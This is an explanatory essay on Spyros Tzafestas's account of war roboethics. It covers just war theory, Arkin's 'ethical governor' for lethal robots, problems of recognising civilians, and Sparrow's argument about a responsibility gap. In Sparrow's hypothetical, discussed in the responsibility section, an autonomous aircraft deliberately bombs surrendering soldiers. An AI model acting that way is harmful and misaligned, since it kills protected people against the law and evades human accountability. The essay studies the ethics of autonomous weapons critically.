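# Spyros Tzafestas on the Ethics of War Robots and Autonomous Weapons

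## What did Tzafestas write about war robots, and how does he use just war theory?

War roboethics is the part of robot ethics that deals with military robots. Its hardest questions concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Spyros Tzafestas, a Greek control engineer, surveyed the subject twice for newcomers, in chapter 9 of the textbook *Roboethics* (2016) and in one section of a review article with the same main title (2018).

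Tzafestas was born in Corfu in 1939 and trained in physics and control engineering. According to *Spyros Tzafestas*, his staff profile at the National Technical University of Athens, he earned a doctorate from Southampton in 1969, held a chair at Patras, and directed the Athens robotics laboratory until he retired in 2006. The profile lists ethics last among his research interests, after intelligent control and planning robot movements.

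*Roboethics* is an introductory book. In the preface, Tzafestas calls it "convenient for novices in the field" and suggests it as a supplement to robotics courses. Its twelve chapters run to about 200 pages and cover four main areas of roboethics: medical robots, assistive robots for people with impairments, service and social robots, and war robots. He discusses driverless cars and cyborgs as further topics in a later chapter. In the 2018 article he made both main branches of roboethics, but he still placed military robots, especially lethal autonomous ones, at the center of the field. The roboticist George Bekey, who reviewed the book in November 2015, found it "remarkably complete and concise". Bekey had co-written *Robots in War* (2009) with Lin and Abney, a paper that Tzafestas cites in the war chapter.

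That chapter runs from page 139 to page 154. Tzafestas first defines war, then gives about five pages to the ethics of war in general, more than half of them to just war theory. The section on robots starts on page 146 and has four headings: firing decision, discrimination, responsibility and proportionality. Proportionality takes up less than a page. He then presents three arguments against autonomous weapons: that nobody can program the laws of war, that humans should stay in the firing decision, and that robots lower the barriers to war.

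Tzafestas wrote none of the twenty works in the chapter's reference list, which includes Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, papers by the early critics Robert Sparrow and Noel Sharkey, a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", and *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay by Anderson and Waxman, two legal scholars who oppose a ban. So the chapter is a survey of other people's arguments, and readers will often want to consult the originals.

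Tzafestas dates Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* to 2000, but it came out in 2009. Arkin is the roboticist who proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block a robot's unlawful shots. His book came out after the objections of Sparrow (2007) and Sharkey (2008), but the wrong date places it years before them. Arkin had, however, already published a technical report on the idea in 2007.

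### Realism, pacifism and just war theory

In both texts, Tzafestas sorts views on the ethics of war into three traditions. Realists see war as inevitable in a world with no authority above states. In the 2018 article, he distinguishes descriptive realists, who hold that states cannot behave morally in wartime, from prescriptive realists, who hold that a prudent state is obliged to act amorally toward other states. Pacifists reject all war because they object to killing, and particularly to mass killing for political reasons. Just war theorists think some wars are permissible and set moral conditions for both going to war and fighting it.

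Of the three views Tzafestas lists, just war theory is the most useful for judging a weapon, because only it supplies tests that one weapon might pass and another fail. A descriptive realist has little reason to ask whether an armed robot is just, since on this view no state would act on the answer. A pacifist would object to any armed robot, since on this view killing for political reasons is wrong whether a soldier or a machine does it. The tests are presumably why Tzafestas builds everything that follows on just war theory, though he does not defend it against the other two views in the 2018 article.

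Others applied just war theory to robots before Tzafestas did. In the literature review that opens the book, he reports Arkin's view that armed robots must strictly obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force. On this view, designers need to understand just war theory before they can build such a robot.

Just war theory has three parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war. The 2018 article names six conditions for it but doesn't explain them, so their usual meanings are given below.

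- Just cause: the war answers a grave wrong, typically an armed attack.
- Right intention: the state fights for that cause, and does not use it as cover for some other gain.
- Legitimate authority and declaration: whoever has the right to decide on war has decided, and has said so publicly.
- Last resort: no peaceful alternative with a reasonable prospect remains.
- Proportionality: the good that the war as a whole can achieve outweighs the harm it will do.
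- Chance of success: the state does not spend lives on a hopeless fight.

Tzafestas also discusses authority in a note to chapter 9. He writes that most countries now think an armed response to aggression needs prior approval from the United Nations Security Council, unless a threat is imminent. This requirement is stricter than the UN Charter, which lets a state under armed attack defend itself before the Council has acted.

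*Jus in bello* covers conduct during a war, whatever its cause. Tzafestas names five principles. Soldiers must discriminate between combatants and civilians, use proportionate force, treat prisoners of war humanely, avoid weapons and methods that are evil in themselves, and not answer the enemy's violations with their own. *Jus post bellum*, the third part, concerns how wars end. Tzafestas notes that no global law covers it and relies instead on general human rights to life and liberty.

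He later applies two principles to robots, discrimination and proportionality, and his wording of both needs careful reading. He writes, for discrimination, that it is immoral to kill civilians. Taken literally, that is stricter than international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict may be fought. Article 51 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes, provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Suppose a commander bombs an arms depot, knowing that the blast will probably kill two civilians who live next door. The commander has aimed at a military objective with a weapon that can hit it, so whether the attack is lawful depends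 on proportionality, which requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

Proportionality matters only if some killing of civilians is allowed. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, connects this allowance to the doctrine of double effect, which excuses some unintended killing of innocents. He credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas.

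Tzafestas uses "proportionality" in three senses in the 2018 article without separating them. Among the conditions for going to war, it applies to the war as a whole. Among the principles of conduct, it limits soldiers to force proportional to their goal, and he does not mention civilians. He states the legal rule, which weighs civilian harm against military gain, only when he discusses robots, and this is the sense that matters for autonomous weapons.

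### How robots enter the framework

According to Tzafestas, a war fought with robots falls under at least all the rules of just war, and robots add "new rules". His four headings for these make a useful checklist, but they are hardly new rules. Discrimination and proportionality are old rules that he applies to a new kind of weapon. He describes the current situation under "firing decision" and asks a question under "responsibility".

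Tzafestas writes that a human operator still makes the decision to fire, but that the gap between human and autonomous firing keeps shrinking. The notes to chapter 9 define three terms for the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and fires. With a human on the loop, the robot can select targets and fire while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the robot selects targets and fires with no human input after activation.

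Anderson and Waxman describe how a single machine might move through these positions. They imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. The first version scans for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. A later version attacks unless the operator vetoes the attack. A still later version fires by itself and requests authorization only when it estimates that damage to civilians would exceed a set level. The human is then out of the loop for most shots, although no single change looked dramatic. A human on the loop may also have little real control, since Anderson and Waxman mention systems in which the observer would have very little time to override anything.

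Tzafestas' claim that humans still make the firing decision was too broad when he published it. Nine years earlier, Lin and colleagues had described the US Navy's Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming missiles, as making attack decisions without human approval. Anderson and Waxman list Phalanx, the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as autonomous weapons already in limited defensive use, with operators who switch them on and can override them. In the chapter's terms, those operators are "on the loop". The term "autonomous weapon" therefore covers some systems that a human supervises.

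Tzafestas gives two reasons to doubt that war robots can meet the requirement of discrimination. First, robots differ enormously in their ability to tell lawful from unlawful targets, and he judged that those of 2018 were far from able to do so reliably by sight, even at close range. Second, there is no clear definition of a civilian. Here he cites a "1944 Geneva Convention" that leaves the definition to common sense, but the convention dates from 1949. Sharkey's 2009 article has the same wrong year and the same remark about common sense, so Tzafestas may well have taken both from Sharkey's work.

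Tzafestas's 2018 article omits an important part of the 1977 Protocol, the rule for people whose status is in doubt. He reports that the Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not an active combatant. Article 50, as Sharkey quotes it, excludes members of certain listed categories from the definition and then adds that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Soldiers can follow this rule when they cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, and engineers can use it to decide what a robot should do in the same situation.

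Tzafestas lists those who might be to blame for an unlawful killing, including the designer, the head of government and the robot itself, but he does not settle who is responsible.

Tzafestas' passage on proportionality follows Anderson and Waxman almost word for word, but one change alters the rule. They write that "any use of a weapon" must involve weighing military advantage against civilian harm, while he writes that "any weapon" must undergo the evaluation. On his wording, a robot could pass the test once, before anyone deploys it, much as a new weapon passes a legal review. In law the test applies to each attack, because the advantage and the harm depend on what is being attacked, where and when. Anderson and Waxman illustrate this by contrasting infantry fighting in a city with machines fighting under the sea, where there may be no civilians. An autonomous weapon must therefore either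 apply the test itself at each attack or have its use limited so tightly by a human that the answer is settled beforehand.

Tzafestas leaves much of just war theory out of his four headings. None of the six conditions for going to war has its own heading, and he returns to the subject only in the objection that robots make war easier to start. He does not return to the treatment of prisoners either, although Lin and colleagues point out that a robot would have to recognize enemies who are wounded or have surrendered. They also apply *jus post bellum* to robots that patrol streets or enforce a curfew, which may make it harder for an occupying force to win the population's trust, and so harder to reach a lasting peace. Tzafestas had access to their paper and could have taken the framework further.

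He also relies on Anderson and Waxman for his account of the opponents of autonomous weapons. They describe people for whom autonomy "as such is the problem" and no regulation could be enough; he writes in the 2018 article that autonomy "itself is the problem" and that mere control would never satisfy the opponents. The first two objections he lists match the first two of Anderson and Waxman's four, in the same order. Anderson and Waxman disagree with these objections and present them in order to answer them, but the 2018 article omits their answers.

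### The case for war robots

The 2018 section opens with supporters' claims that war robots save soldiers' lives and can safely clear streets and seas of improvised bombs. Supporters also say autonomous weapons could fight "more ethically and effectively than human soldiers", who may overreact and break the laws of war out of anger, fatigue or vengeance.

The quoted words also appear in the abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper, as do the points about saved lives, bombs, anger, vengeance and fatigue. The point about clearing seas comes from the paper's first page. Tzafestas' paragraph cites only his own book. He makes two changes. He attributes the advantages to "supporters", whereas Lin and colleagues state them in their own voice before turning to the risks, in a paper that the US Navy's research office sponsored. He also writes that soldiers overstep the laws of war, rather than the rules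 of engagement. This is a more serious charge, since a military can make its own orders stricter than the law requires.

These advantages support different kinds of robots. Bomb clearance needs only unarmed robots, and it was by far the better-tested use when Lin and colleagues wrote. They cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralized 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. Sharkey gives a similar number of ground robots in the two countries and adds that only three were armed. Remote control also protects soldiers, as long as the operator is far away. Only the claimed advantage about emotion clearly requires autonomy, since a remote operator can still be angry or tired.

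Lin and colleagues support that claim with evidence that Tzafestas leaves out of his 2018 summary. In 2006 a US Army team surveyed troops in Iraq about their mental health and, for the first time, about battlefield ethics. The sample included 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behavior. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants themselves. Lin and colleagues add that nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their ethics training.

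The survey also gives some support to the idea that emotion is to blame. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and that the same was true of soldiers with heavy combat exposure and those with signs of a mental health problem. These are correlations, but they are what advocates of robots would expect.

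Even so, the figures are weaker evidence than Lin and colleagues take them to be. They describe the 10 percent as troops who mistreated a noncombatant unnecessarily, which suggests violence, but Wood explains that the survey team counted stealing from a noncombatant and needlessly damaging property as well as hitting and kicking. None of these acts involves deciding whom to shoot, which is the decision an autonomous weapon would take over. The attitudes are even weaker evidence, because people do not always act on them. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, went further and told reporters that the troops had not acted on such thoughts at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent who said they had.

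The survey also covers only soldiers. To conclude that robots would behave better, one also needs to know how often robots would attack the wrong people, which a survey of soldiers can't measure. For robots, Lin and colleagues could offer only a handful of accidents. In the worst of them, in October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

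Following Arkin, they answer that a robot need only commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do, not always act rightly. They suggest that engineers could meet this standard without solving ethics, by programming the robot to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, though they concede that this may be less simple than it first appears.

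## Can the laws of war be programmed into a robot?

The first objection on Tzafestas' list, the "inability to program war laws", applies to the suggestion by Lin and colleagues. His one sentence of explanation in the 2018 article makes a weaker claim, calling the programming "a very difficult and challenging task for the present and the future". In the same section he asks designers to do part of it, writing that the design and programming of any autonomous weapon should respect proportionality.

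In the first chapter of *Roboethics*, Tzafestas writes that it would be very difficult, "if not impossible", to describe ethics precisely enough to embed it in a robot. Three pages later he reports Arkin's demand for strict obedience to the laws of war, but does not explain how a robot could obey them if nobody can write the rules down. The two passages conflict less than they seem to, because the laws of war are much narrower than ethics. States have already agreed on a written text, and a robot could obey a rule against bombing hospitals without any theory of why bombing them is wrong. The objection is therefore strongest against the parts of the law that require judgment, and Arkin's attempt to program a robot to follow the laws of war helps to identify those parts.

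### How the ethical governor works

The ethical governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. If the robot proposes a lethal action, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a nonlethal one. Arkin summarized the test in a paper for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017). The attack must violate no prohibition drawn from humanitarian law or the rules of engagement, and a human commander must have issued an order that requires it.

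The governor stores each rule as a short record called a constraint. The record contains:

- the type of rule, which is either a prohibition or an obligation to use force
- its origin, such as the laws of war
- a brief and a full description in ordinary English, for the operator to read
- a class, such as discrimination or proportionality, which helps to order the checks
- a switch that makes the rule active or inactive for the current mission
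- a logical formula that the computer can evaluate

For example, one prohibition protects cultural property. Its formula is true when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and in Arkin's design two people must approve any change to them. Rules of engagement go into a short-term store because they differ from mission to mission.

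The checks begin only if a human has authorized lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. They then run in this order:

1. The robot's sensors and recognition software label the target, for instance as a combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a minimum that someone set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
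2. The governor turns the available data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone", and compares them with every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor treats it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. At least one active obligation must require force. An attack that is merely lawful does not pass.
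4. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and buildings for different weapons and release points, and looks for a combination with acceptable harm.
5. If a combination passes, the robot fires. If the governor blocks the attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan.

For the fourth step, the governor needs a limit on acceptable harm. Arkin's group used a table that rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5 and classes expected harm as none, low, medium or high. It allows no collateral damage for a target rated 1, low damage for a 2, medium damage for a 3 or 4, and high damage for a 5. The researchers described these values as purely hypothetical.

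### What the prototype showed

By 2009, Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a prototype running in a simulator. A simulated drone carried four missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs along a set route, with permission to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two marked zones. For the demonstration, the researchers made the drone propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

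In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi, and a rule of engagement required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, and selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

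These runs show that the program can apply its rules in the intended order. They provide little evidence about whether a robot would recognize real soldiers, because both scenarios start after the drone has confidently identified an enemy. Arkin's group called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. The weapon statistics were also invented, so the estimated casualties don't show how many people a real attack would kill.

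The cemetery scenario also shows how much programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code. The legal text in the constraint prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the formula prohibits attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The formula is stricter, since soldiers standing in a cemetery are not cultural property. The programmers chose this stricter rule, though a commander may well prefer it.

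In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, a 2010 interview, the philosopher Peter Asaro objects to Arkin's approach partly for this reason. He argues that robots cannot interpret how rules apply to real situations, so designers build in their own interpretation of the law and their assumptions about the world. He adds that rules of engagement are sometimes vague or inconsistent, and that even soldiers don't always understand when those rules apply. Arkin later listed similar difficulties in the UNODA paper: ethical rules are usually abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they call for are often vague, and they may conflict in a particular case.

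I should not be taken to mean that interpretation is unique to robots.

Military lawyers also interpret the law when they write orders for soldiers. But a soldier can notice when an order does not fit the situation, while the governor can only apply its formula.

### A worked example

An invented case shows where the program needs a judgment of value. Suppose a drone has orders to destroy rocket launchers and finds one beside a row of houses. Its software is 96 percent certain of the identification, and the required minimum is 95 percent. No prohibition applies. The governor then finds the least harmful release point for each weapon:

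| Weapon | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 90% | 6 |
| Missile | 70% | 1 |
| Cannon | 20% | 0.1 |

Suppose also that the programmers define "low" harm as up to two expected deaths, "medium" as up to five and "high" as more than five. If the launcher has a necessity rating of 1, the drone may not attack, because even the cannon carries some risk to civilians. With a rating of 2, 3 or 4, the governor rejects the bomb and selects the missile. With a rating of 5, it allows the bomb, and the expected deaths rise from one to six.

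A computer can do much of this. It can compare 96 with 95, check a map for hospitals, estimate deaths from a blast radius and look up the result in a table, although its estimates are only as accurate as the data. But people have to choose the minimum certainty, the boundaries between the harm categories and the rating of the launcher.

A better formula could not supply these numbers. Suppose the launcher would otherwise kill 40 of the commander's soldiers. The bomb would save 36 of them on average and kill six civilians, while the missile would save 28 and kill one. The bomb would therefore save eight more soldiers but kill five more civilians. The law prohibits "excessive" civilian harm, but it doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for each soldier saved. An engineer can program any ratio, but the person who chooses it is making the moral decision.

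The order of the search also matters, because in the published outline of the algorithm the governor checks the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one with acceptable harm. At a rating of 5, it would select the bomb without checking the missile. This is hard to reconcile with the 1977 Protocol, which separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm when they choose a weapon. A programmer could easily make the governor compare all the weapons, but would then have to decide how many extra deaths a higher chance of success is worth.

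Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, distinguishes two proportionality problems. The "easy" problem is choosing the weapon and aim that reduce civilian harm, and the US military already had software for it. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In Sharkey's example of a target near a school with 200 children, the software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50 but could not show that killing 50 children was justified. The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but for the hard one it relies on a table that people filled in beforehand.

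Asaro doubts that any automated system could solve the hard problem, because the answer depends on moral values and strategic understanding that nobody can formalize. He expects some utilitarians and decision theorists to reply that they can quantify the value of lives and targets. He thinks their methods only collect the values people already assign and cannot establish values independently of humans.

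This seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the governor than it may appear. Arkin can accept that the values come from people, since his design has people set them. But they must do so before they know the details of the attack. Little may change if a commander rates a fixed target an hour before a strike and knows what is around it, but if a drone searches a city for days, the rating may rest on circumstances that no longer hold. How far proportionality can be programmed therefore depends on how long the robot operates alone and how much its surroundings can change.

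### Recognizing a civilian

All of this assumes that the robot can identify what it sees. Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors may detect a human but reveal little else, and he notes that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. Robots also lack the common sense to understand what is happening around them. His example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air and dives into enemy radars. It can detect from the signal that a radar is not friendly, but not whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft site or the roof of a school.

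Sharkey applies this directly to the governor, calling it a "back-end system" that depends on information from recognition systems others have yet to build. This is fair, and it matches the assumption Arkin's group stated. But he goes too far when he calls the work merely a suggestion and writes that it has no inference engine. The prototype had a simple one that evaluated the logical formulas, though it had nothing like common sense.

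Parts of these arguments are out of date. Sharkey thought that limited discrimination in narrow circumstances might be possible within fifty years, but image recognition has improved much faster than that suggests. Tzafestas' judgment that robots were far from reliable discrimination by sight describes the technology of 2018. The lack of a definition is also less of an obstacle than it was, because engineers can train recognition software on labeled examples without defining what it should recognize. But somebody still has to label the examples, and a picture may not show whether a person is a combatant. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his house, and telling which requires knowing what he is doing and why.

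High accuracy can also mislead when civilians greatly outnumber combatants. If 100 of a town's 10,000 people are combatants, software that classifies 99 percent of each group correctly will flag 99 combatants and 99 civilians, so half of the people it flags will be civilians. On a front line where nearly everyone is a soldier, the same software would flag few civilians. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show whether a robot or a human soldier discriminates well enough.

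In a more recent legal paper, *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) describe an ongoing debate over whether autonomous weapons can outperform humans, but they take no side. They also note that armies already use AI extensively in current conflicts, including systems that gather intelligence and help people choose targets. This shows that armies find the systems useful, but it is not evidence that the systems identify civilians well. Critics also worry that the people who use them defer too readily to their recommendations.

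### Better than a human soldier?

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin defended the standard that Lin and colleagues had taken from him, that robots should do better than human soldiers. In his view, using robots that met this standard would save civilian lives and might even be a moral duty. The US Army partly funded his research, but he was modest about its results, calling them "baby-steps". He expected robots to reach the standard "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations. In the 2017 UNODA paper, he wrote that battlefield use of such ethical software was probably a decade or two away, which puts the early end of his forecast in 2027.

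The most convincing of Arkin's reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot out of fear, whereas an army can accept the loss of a robot that waits. This advantage doesn't require the robot to understand the law any better than a soldier does. Waiting also fits the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The governor can approximate this rule by requiring a high minimum certainty before the robot fires.

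Arkin's other reasons are weaker. He expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more information and to avoid the human habit of forcing new information into an existing belief. He reports that this habit may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But Asaro points out that in 2003 Patriot missile systems in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down. Telling people apart in a town is surely harder than telling aircraft apart.

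Asaro concedes that a programmer with enough time can probably build a system that beats humans at any well-defined task. He denies that this would hold in general, because the real world keeps producing situations that the designers did not anticipate. Tzafestas similarly wrote in 2018 that the rules of a single ethical theory can hardly cover every situation in a changing world. Arkin partly answers this objection by restricting robots to narrow situations, but that leaves the case for them weakest in fighting among civilians, where soldiers' mistakes are a large part of the problem he wants to solve.

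Asaro likes the governor as a safety device for weapons that people control. It could warn an operator that an attack looks unlawful and require a deliberate override. If it can do this, an autonomous robot should have to outperform a soldier who has the governor's help, not just an unaided one. The soldier would have many of the software's benefits, including its map of hospitals and its estimates of civilian harm, and could still notice what the software had missed. The soldier might also ignore good warnings or trust bad ones, so this arrangement would need testing as well.

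### Would perfect compliance be enough?

Shany and Shereshevsky raise an objection that would remain even if engineers solved every problem above. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, so soldiers can show more restraint than the law demands. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would apply force to the full extent the law allows. They take an example from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

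The governor partly answers this objection, because it lets the robot fire only when an attack is both lawful and required by an order. But once such an order exists and the other checks pass, the robot fires. With an order to engage enemy soldiers, it would have shot the man with the trousers. A programmer could add an exception for half-dressed soldiers, but no list of exceptions can provide what Shany and Shereshevsky value, which is the possibility of a change of heart that nobody foresaw.

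It is unclear how much this freedom protects people in practice. It also lets soldiers kill people they should spare, and a handful of stories cannot show how often they use it for mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that their case rests on the value of human choice, whether or not it reduces deaths. This may not persuade someone who cares mainly about saving civilians if robots kill fewer of them.

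## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

In the 2018 article, Tzafestas names six candidates for blame and punishment when an autonomous robot does unauthorized harm: the designer, the manufacturer, the controller or supervisor, the military commander, the head of government and the robot itself. He calls the question of whom to blame "very complicated" and writes that it needs deeper discussion as robots gain autonomy.

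Tzafestas's war chapter cites a much bolder answer from the philosopher Sparrow (2007), who argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does, and that armies therefore must not use one.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not misread the scene. It attacks although its information shows that the soldiers are surrendering, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to frighten other troops. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and argues as follows:

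1. Under *jus in bello*, the rules for conduct in war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for deaths in the war.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
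5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow calls a machine "autonomous" only if it acts on reasons of its own and revises them as it learns. The ability to select and attack targets without further human action is not enough. In a later interview in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he distinguished such a machine from two simpler kinds of robot. With a remote-controlled robot, the person who fires is responsible. A robot that reacts automatically is like a landmine, however sophisticated its computer, and whoever placed it, ordered its use or designed it is responsible. He said no military robot of the time came anywhere near real autonomy. So his argument does not cover Phalanx, the ship defense system, and it probably would not cover a robot with Arkin's ethical governor either, since people write the governor's rules.

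### How large is the gap?

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. The first is that they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepts the risk. This only moves the responsibility to someone else. The second is that programmers are no more responsible for an autonomous machine than parents are for children who have left home. But unlike parents, the programmers created the machine to kill people and sold it to an army. Sparrow makes an exception for negligence, and releasing a weapon may itself be negligent if the engineers know they can't predict what it will do.

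Sparrow's argument about the commander relies on a comparison with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who command them do not fully control them, yet the children are too young to be blamed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept that sometimes no one is responsible for a killing. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 by two ten-year-old boys, whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen it. But they deny that killings by child soldiers are such a case. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in and around Uganda, armed abducted children and led them into actions where unjust killings were likely, so he is responsible for those killings. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive off alone in a car is responsible if the learner crashes.

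In the interview, years before their paper, Sparrow had taken a different view. He said that whoever conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them, but not for what they do in battle. This is unconvincing when the killings are easy to foresee, but more convincing when they are not. Suppose a robot has obeyed the laws of war on 10,000 missions and then bombs a column of prisoners. Its commander had no more reason to expect this than the commander of a good soldier who suddenly commits a murder. The soldier is to blame for the murder, but there may be nobody to blame for the bombing. The gap therefore seems real but much smaller than Sparrow suggests, because it is mostly limited to rare failures of weapons that people had good reason to trust.

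Sparrow argues that the robot itself cannot be held responsible because it cannot be punished. He considers docking its wages, confining it or destroying it, but thinks none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us. A machine that could suffer like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Punishment is an imperfect test of responsibility, because a war criminal who dies before trial is still responsible. But Sparrow's conclusion that the robot is not responsible looks right for any weapon that exists or is likely soon.

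*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the same journal, contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption. That assumption may be that a machine can really decide to kill but not be to blame for it. But children make real decisions for which we don't fully blame them, so the idea is not obviously incoherent.

### Does the gap rule out the weapons?

Even if nobody would be responsible for some deaths, Sparrow's argument against the weapons also needs his first premise to be true. One of his reasons for it is that without a culprit there can be no prosecution, and the laws of war lose much of their force. Another is respect. He writes that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody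 responsible.

A hypothetical case gives a reason to doubt the premise. Suppose gunners attacking a village would carelessly kill ten civilians and could be convicted for it, while a robot would kill two and nobody would be to blame. Choosing the gunners so that someone could be convicted would mean eight more deaths, and the villagers might not see that as respect.

Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion without simply counting lives. They compare weapons with bridges. Society sets what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable a bridge has to be. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because the money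 for a stronger one would have done more good elsewhere.

For weapons, regulators would be responsible for setting the standard, engineers for meeting it, and commanders for using the robot within its limits. Regulators are not among Tzafestas' six candidates. If the standard allowed a robot to attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether this distribution of risk is fair to those civilians.

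To answer it, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add one of their own. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
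| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of others. The unequal reduction makes nobody less safe, and Simpson and Müller argue that robots could be like this policy. The army that uses them takes its own soldiers out of danger, and civilians on the other side are also safer if the robots kill fewer of them than human soldiers would. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots pose less risk to those civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible.

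This is a good reply to Sparrow, but the first condition needs to be stricter, because the average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose a robot kills fewer civilians overall but tends to mistake farmers with long tools for riflemen. Farmers would then be in more danger than before, and Simpson and Müller's principle requires precautions for each person. A regulator would have to check the risk to different groups as well as the total.

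They also answer the appeal to respect, arguing that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention and that people will get used to robots as they got used to self-checkout. The comparison is weak, because shoppers can usually choose a cashier. Their other example, artillery, is better. Gunners kill people they never see, and few now think this more disrespectful than killing face to face.

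### Can the law fill the gap?

In the first chapter of *Roboethics*, Tzafestas summarizes another reply, which he credits to "Marino and Tamburini". On his account, they argue that roboticists cannot escape all responsibility merely because they lack full control over what their robots do, and that legal principles can fill the responsibility gap. The original paper, Marino and Tamburrini's *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), is mainly about robots in homes and offices. They wrote it in reply to Andreas Matthias, who had described the gap in 2004.

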